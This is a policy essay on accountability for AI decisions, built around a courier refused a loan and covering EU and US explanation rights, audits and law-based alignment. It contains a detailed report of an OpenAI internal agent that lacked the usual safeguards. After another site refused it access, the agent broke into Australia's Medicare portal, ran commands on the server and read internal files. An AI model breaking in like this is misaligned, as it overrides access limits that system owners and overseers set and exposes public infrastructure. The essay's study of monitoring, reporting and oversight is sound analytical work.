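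The union would need more than letters to work this out. Members who get their loans have no reason to contact it, so if it collects only complaints, it will have 80 refusals but won't know how many applications there were. It also needs each member's income and debt, since people who have been ill may be refused because they earned less. The bank would have to supply the approved and refused cases in the same format, with the figures it used and the version of the model that decided each case. The union would then need somebody who can do the statistics. Meeting these needs is a separate task from writing a plain letter.

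Journalists have done this kind of work without explanations of individual decisions. In 2016, reporters at ProPublica obtained the scores that Northpointe's risk-assessment tool had given to more than 7,000 people arrested in one Florida county, and checked who was charged with new crimes over the next two years. Among people who were not charged, the tool had rated black defendants as higher risk almost twice as often as white defendants, a pattern no defendant could have found from their own score. Northpointe disputed the reporters' measure of fairness, but both sides could argue about it because the scores and outcomes were available.

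The Houston teachers sued through a union, the Houston Federation of Teachers. In its 2017 ruling, the court quoted the district's explanation that correcting one teacher's data would mean rerunning the analysis for the whole district, which could change everyone else's scores. So a teacher who found a mistake in her own record could not have worked out her correct score without data on her colleagues. An outside expert could examine that data under a duty of confidentiality, but the district could not simply send it to every teacher.

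A representative may also want to challenge choices made long before the decision. *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023) contrasts appeals after a decision with "contestability by design", which would let people challenge a system at any stage of its life. It proposes explaining the choices people made while developing and deploying the system, including information about its training data. The proposal still needs testing, but it fits cases like Robodebt, where the fault lay in the design. A patients' group could use such an explanation to ask why a hospital had trained its model on people under 65. A patient who received only her own result would have little reason to think of that question.

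Representatives have interests of their own. The union might accept a rule that helps most couriers but leaves out the few who have been ill for longer than six months, and a newspaper may lose interest once it has published its story. Patients may not want a group to see their records. The people they represent therefore need to be able to find out, in terms they can follow, what their representative has agreed to, and to pursue their own cases if they disagree. The courier might be glad that her union had persuaded the bank to stop counting illness against future applicants, but she would still need somebody to reopen her own application.

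## Trained accountability and existing institutions: gains, conflicts and costs

Where the courier lives partly determines whether anyone has to reopen her application. In the European Union, she may be able to insist that a person look at it again. In the United States, a lender must give her the reasons for its decision but does not have to reconsider it. These duties apply however the developer trained the model, but the training can make them easier or harder to meet.

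### What lenders already owe the people they refuse

Suppose the courier lives in Vienna. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that seriously affect someone. A bank may still make such a decision about her if it is necessary for a contract with her, if she explicitly consents, or if legislation allows it. When the bank relies on the contract or her consent, it must let her state her view, contest the decision and have a person intervene. Article 15 also entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The organisation that decides why and how to use her data, here the bank, owes her all this.

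In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. Before the ruling, the agency could claim that it only supplied a number, and the lender could claim that a member of staff had made the decision, so both could deny making an automated decision.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), the Court considered what counts as meaningful information. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because Dun & Bradstreet's automated check rated the customer a poor risk. The Court held that the customer could demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. Stating how far different data would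 have changed the result might be enough, and such a statement would be close to the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues proposed.

A bank with a six-line scorecard could comply by sending a short letter, but a bank that used a language model would have to establish that the reasons in its letter were the real ones. Training the model for legibility alone would not ensure that they were.

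Article 86 of the EU's AI Act reaches further, because it applies even if a loan officer makes the final decision based on the model's output. It covers most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring and eligibility for public benefits, so it could help the hotel worker too. The deployer has to explain clearly what part the system played in the procedure and what the main elements of the decision were. People can use Article 86 only where EU law doesn't already give them the same right.

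It is unclear whether the right in Article 86 already applies. The Act's general start date was 2 August 2026, but an amending law known as the Omnibus, in force since July, postponed the duties for these high-risk systems until 2 December 2027. Article 86 is outside the chapter that contains those duties, so read literally, it already applies. However, it covers only high-risk systems, and the Omnibus appears to have postponed the rules for classifying them too. A bank's lawyers would presumably argue that nobody can use the right before December 2027.

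A legible model would help the bank explain the main elements of a decision, but its output could not show what part the model played in the procedure, because that depends on how staff use the output. If the loan officer has followed the model's verdict in all 900 cases, the courier has good reason to want to know, but the bank would have to record how often the officer follows it.

American lenders work under older rules. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, generally give a lender 30 days from a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses her credit, the lender must state its main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them, and it can't just write that she failed to reach a qualifying score. The official commentary requires the reasons to describe accurately the factors that the lender considered or scored, and advises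 that giving more than four is unlikely to help. But the lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted against her, so it may write "length of residence" without adding that she moved too recently.

So a lender might satisfy Regulation B by giving "income" as its reason for refusing the courier, without telling her that the four months mattered. A legible model could easily exceed this minimum by naming the months it had treated as a gap, but it couldn't give her an appeal. Although she can sue a lender that fails to give its reasons, the regulation doesn't require a lender to reconsider a refusal it has explained correctly.

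Lawmakers in two states have taken up audits, which give the account to a specialist instead of the affected person. Illinois SB 315 would make developers of the most powerful models answer to outside auditors for their safety practices. California AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would have auditors enrol with the state and let members of the public report auditors' misconduct. Legible records would let an auditor review more cases, but given OpenAI's findings about Astra, it would be unwise to rely only on what a model writes about its own work. An audit helps the courier if it uncovers the penalty for illness and somebody can make the bank remove it.

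### An AI agent in the Medicare portal

Lending laws concern decisions about a known person. In June 2026, an AI agent broke into an Australian government website, and the government and parliament had to get an account of the breach afterwards. OpenAI and Anthropic later acknowledged that they could choose whether to tell the victims of such breaches, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

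OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives a timeline based on government emails. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file.

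Nobody in Australia noticed the breach. OpenAI found it while reviewing billions of past runs, and its security team had recorded it by 12 August. Australia's deputy prime minister met OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, in early September, but the company gave formal notice only about a week later, on 10 September, by emailing an inbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tip-offs from the public. Staff saw the email the next afternoon, confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach on 24 September.

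| Period in 2026 | Days | Who had the information |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 | OpenAI, in records that it had not yet reviewed |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 | OpenAI's security team |
| 10 to 24 September | 14 | OpenAI and the Australian government |

Training the agent to stop when the portal refused it access could have prevented the breach. If the agent had broken in anyway but reported it, OpenAI could have known in June. Monitoring software can provide much the same warning. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later said that an alarm now goes off when a model in training uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. This let the company warn the New South Wales government of another breach within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*. But an honest agent would not by itself have shortened the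 other 43 days, which depended on what people did with the news.

Most of what the public heard was reassuring. In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company's review had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records. The spokesperson said the information it did reach included aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Ministers called the impact relatively minor. If these accounts are right, the agent exposed the agency's data but no patient's, and there were no patients to notify individually.

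An Australian who wanted to check this had little evidence to use, because OpenAI supplied the first assurance and the government has withheld the full report of its own review. On 18 September, the agency's chief information security officer also wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree to publish nothing "without mutual agreement". Security teams often keep quiet about a flaw until someone has fixed it, but the portal had already been offline for three days when he wrote this.

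The parliamentary hearing on 6 October produced more information, including an admission that a company would be unlikely to put in a press release. Kwon flew to Sydney to answer questions, though The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) notes that Altman declined to appear. Kwon apologised and said the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. Staff had also seen the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical people to tell. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Kwon agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not sent its email.

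Parliament also obtained an account from the government. In November, a minister tabled almost 100 pages of emails and messages after a senator asked for them. They show that nobody told Australia's AI Safety Institute about the breach for nine days.

Consequences have been weak so far. The federal police said they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, and HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* predicts no consequences for OpenAI. On 10 November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. Albanese said they included mandatory reporting, but the recommendation quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) is only that the government "consider" it. Services Australia helped carry out the review, although the breach was at its own portal.

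The Australian government plans to introduce legislation in 2027. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report incidents quickly or refusing independent checks. Officials will also consider making it an offence for a company to develop a harmful model without taking reasonable steps to prevent the harm.

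Bovens requires only that consequences be possible, and when Kwon appeared in October, the government was already considering new rules. The company had also changed how it notified people. In that sense OpenAI was answerable to the committee, but a company with less to lose in Australia might have sent a written statement instead of appearing. OpenAI may yet face a penalty elsewhere. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) mention a suit that California filed against OpenAI on 16 November over several alleged cyberattacks. The state alleges that the company tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety.

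### Law, contracts and votes

Some writers want AI systems to take their standards from existing institutions rather than from developers. Nay (2023) argues in *Law Informs Code* that developers should align AI with democratically endorsed law. Developers are disconnected from the people their systems affect, and when a company tries to build "ethics" into a model, it is unclear who gets a say. A legislature can settle the matter with an authority that surveys and developers' own beliefs lack, and a court can decide what a statute means when people disagree.

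Nay wants AI to do more than obey the law. A model would learn from statutes, judgments and contracts how people communicate goals that they can't spell out in full. No contract covers every eventuality, so lawyers also use broad standards such as fiduciary duty, which obliges someone to act loyally in another person's interest, and courts apply these standards to situations that nobody foresaw. A model that had learned from such cases might handle an applicant who has been in hospital better than one with a fixed list of rules.

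Contractualist alignment has to estimate what people would agree to, whereas Nay can point to what legislatures have enacted. But Nay concedes that law partly reflects who held power in the past and is an imperfect record of what citizens want. Law also has gaps. A model that had learned Australian law would not have found a clear duty to report the Medicare breach. Nor does knowing the law oblige anyone to answer for breaking it. Government lawyers, for example, had raised doubts about Robodebt before it began.

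Blycha and colleagues want the law to constrain an agent while it is acting. In their proposed Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), a registry ties each agent to an identified legal person, such as a company. Contracts and other legal instruments, written so that software can apply them, set out what the agent may do. While the agent works, software checks its conduct against them, taking account of the legislation in force at the time. The architecture also includes a "legal kill switch" for revoking an agent's authority.

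Their main concern is attribution. Current technical protocols can establish that an agent exists and that someone gave it access, but not who is legally responsible for it. AULA could therefore help in cases like that of the OpenClaw agent, whose operator nobody could identify. It would add less where the deployer is known, as in *Moffatt v Air Canada*, which Blycha and colleagues cite. In that 2024 case, a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

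AULA might not have prevented the Medicare breach, because the agent, which exploited a flaw in the server, might also have got round a check on its registration. With a registered identity in the server's logs, investigators would at least have known whom to question, if somebody had read the logs. Blycha and colleagues argue that economies will need infrastructure of this kind, but they list empirical validation as an open question and participants outside the framework as a limitation.

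Contracts also tend to protect the people who sign them. The bank and the software company would negotiate what the lending agent may do without the courier. They might have no reason to include a clause requiring the agent to explain refusals, and she might be unable to enforce it if they did. Legislation could require the clause and let her enforce it, but then her protection would come from a parliament, and AULA would be a way of carrying out its decision.

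Bogiatzis-Gibbons, in *Beyond Individual Accountability* (2024), argues that accountability procedures leave out the important decision of whether to use AI in a given field at all. In standards bodies and professional groups, people with particular qualifications settle questions of value, and most of those affected are absent. The paper calls instead for democratic control, in a weak or a strong form. The weak form covers only governments' own use of AI. Under it, citizens must know which systems exist, as they can from the public registers in Helsinki and Amsterdam. Valid laws must authorise the systems, and a body independent of the executive must supervise them. The strong form covers all AI and would use institutions such as citizens' assemblies, which might decide, for example, whether AI should be used in child protection at all.

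Holding people accountable for a system after the fact can leave some harm unrepaired. Kentucky withdrew an error-prone program for detecting welfare fraud, but the automation and deskilling of its social work remained. Penalising the program's designers would not have restored the lost expertise.

One objection is that ordinary citizens don't know enough to control AI. Bogiatzis-Gibbons replies that assemblies can hear expert testimony, but that the experts could capture an assembly unless it hears from competing ones. Another objection is that public control would stifle innovation. Bogiatzis-Gibbons answers that the public needn't guide every technical decision, but accepts that democratic decisions are costly and that it is hard to say exactly whom a system affects. Even if a well-informed public voted for AI lending, the courier would still need a way to contest the refusal.

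Training for accountability could support each of these approaches. A citizens' assembly on AI lending would want to know how the models weigh an applicant's illness. A court enforcing one of AULA's contracts would need a record it could read. A model that can apply credit law is more useful to applicants if it can also explain how it applied that law to them. Training makes such accounts better and easier to produce, so the people who gain most will probably be those who already have a legal right to one.

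### Loyalty to the bank, candour to the courier

The bank pays for the model and may not want the courier to know all the reasons it refused her. Suppose the bank instructs the model to mention only income and debt in its letters, because a reason involving illness could lead to a discrimination claim. The developers' behaviour documents generally give a deployer's instructions more weight than requests from the people whose cases the model handles. If the model complies, the letter leaves out the fact she most needs.

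There is a serious case for making a model loyal to the bank that uses it. A bank can't ask for a frank assessment of an applicant if the model will repeat it to her, just as a client can't speak freely to a lawyer who reports everything to the other side. Banks might also avoid a model that discloses its assessments and buy one with weaker ethical safeguards, which would leave the applicant worse off.

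A lawyer has to keep a client's secrets but may not lie for the client, and a model could follow a similar rule. It could obey an instruction to leave out a reason but refuse to invent another one, and it could state that the letter is incomplete. The courier would then know to press the bank or go to an ombudsman. Where the law already requires accurate reasons, the choice is easier, because the bank has no legitimate interest in sending her an unlawful notice.

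### Trade secrets, other people's data and gaming

Dun & Bradstreet objected that an explanation would reveal its trade secrets. The Court of Justice held that a company that makes this objection must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the customer may see. The Court also found that an Austrian rule that generally denied access if it would endanger a trade secret was incompatible with the GDPR.

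This is a good compromise because it lets an official test the claim of secrecy without giving the model to a competitor. But the official must be able to understand what the company hands over. A developer that makes a model legible only to applicants does not help the official, who may need to see far more than an applicant does.

The Court prescribed the same procedure for other people's personal data. Suppose the bank's model compared the courier with three borrowers on her street who had similar incomes and later missed payments. She might recognise one of them from the details. The bank could tell her the general pattern instead, for example that one in five applicants with a gap like hers missed a payment. It would have to leave the three cases to an auditor, who could check whether they resemble hers.

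Explanations can also help people cheat. If the bank reveals that its model ignores gaps of up to three months, someone with a four-month gap might forge an invoice to make it look shorter. The danger depends on whether an applicant can fake the factor. The bank can check invoices against tax records and bank statements. If the courier pays off a debt to meet the threshold, she really is a safer borrower, so the bank loses nothing by telling her about it.

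Fraud detection is harder, because the method may stop working once people know it. If criminals learn that transfers under 900 pounds don't trigger a check, they will send 890. The AI Act's high-risk list includes credit scoring but exempts systems for detecting financial fraud, which is defensible. But someone the bank wrongly suspects of fraud has a stronger grievance than the courier and may get less of an explanation. An independent reviewer who can see the whole file would provide some protection.

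### Cost and delay

Suppose the bank refuses 2,000 people a month, 5 per cent of them appeal, and each appeal takes two hours of staff time. The bank then spends 200 hours a month on appeals. If clearer letters raised the share who appeal to 15 per cent, it would need 600 hours. It would probably pass the cost on to borrowers, and people would wait longer for a decision on their appeal until the bank hired more reviewers.

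Clearer letters could also save time. Someone who sees that the bank used the right figures may decide not to appeal, and someone who can point to a wrong figure gives the reviewer much less work. A bank could test which effect is larger by sending the new letters to half its refused applicants for three months. It should count the wrong refusals it corrects as well as the hours spent on appeals, because a rise in appeals may mean that people who were entitled to a loan are now asking for it.

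Reconstructing an account of what an agent did can also be expensive. OpenAI said in October that it was spending more than US$500,000 a day on a review in which AI models help search about 50 petabytes of data for incidents like the Medicare breach. Better records made at the time might have reduced the cost but would not have eliminated it, because a reviewer who suspects that an agent left something out still has to search the raw data.

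For some decisions, time matters more than money. A doctor who has to choose a dose within a minute can't read two pages of reasons first, though both doctor and patient can read them later. Kwon told the Australian committee that OpenAI had learned to inform people "even with partial information". A bank could do the same by sending the courier its main reason at once and the detailed figures a week later, as long as her appeal deadline ran from the second letter.

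### Explanations in place of remedies

A model can keep explaining a decision for as long as people ask. Suppose the bank gives refused applicants a chatbot that answers every question politely and accurately but can't change the decision. Complaints fall, applicants report being more satisfied, and the bank closes its appeals desk because fewer people use it. The courier would fully understand why she was refused, but nobody would be left to reverse the decision, and the satisfaction scores would not reveal this problem.

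The Australian hearing is open to a similar complaint, because OpenAI apologised and answered civilly but will probably face no penalty there. But Kwon's answers gave Australia a better basis for drafting a reporting rule, and he told the committee that OpenAI would welcome one. Judges, too, usually need to know the reasons for a decision before they can overturn it. An explanation is more likely to lead to a remedy when someone with power hears it, which doesn't happen when a chatbot talks to a single applicant.

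A regulator could require every explanation to name the office that can reverse the decision and the deadline for appealing, and could make banks publish how many refusals they reverse. A developer could train its model to include the appeal route by default and to tell applicants plainly when the bank hasn't provided one. This training wouldn't create an appeals office, but it would make it harder for a bank to close one without applicants noticing.

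### Who decides who counts

A developer that trains a model to answer to stakeholders must first decide who the stakeholders are. Suppose it decides that a loan's guarantor deserves an explanation as well as the applicant, because the guarantor's money is at stake. The courier's mother, who has offered to guarantee her loan, then receives a letter that mentions an operation the courier had kept to herself. A legislature considering such a rule could hear from banks and patients' groups before it voted, and the courier could vote against members who supported it. If a few of the developer's employees make the choice instead, it could affect every bank that uses the model, and the courier has no vote on who those employees are.

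Nay's approach would help with this example, because data protection law already restricts what the bank may tell her mother about her health. A developer can reply that it often has to act before there is any law to follow. OpenAI had to decide in August what to tell Services Australia, and Australia's legislation won't come before 2027. Kwon said the company was looking for "a standard to apply to our voluntary actions", and that it should probably have talked to more people about how to do that well. A developer could consult affected people before it sets its defaults, and publish those defaults so that legislators can see what a new law would replace.

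The defaults also have to be easy to replace. A model trained early in 2026 might give applicants that August as the start date for the AI Act's high-risk duties, because its training data predates the Omnibus that changed the law. Banks in Vienna and Chicago also need different letters because they operate under different laws. It would be sensible to train models to give accurate reasons and to keep the legal details in instructions that each bank's lawyers can update.

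Legislatures leave people out too, since people who have lost a benefit usually can't afford lobbyists the way banks can. A developer might reasonably train its model to give the hotel worker a fuller explanation than the law requires, but the worker would have no right to it, and the developer could remove it in the next version.
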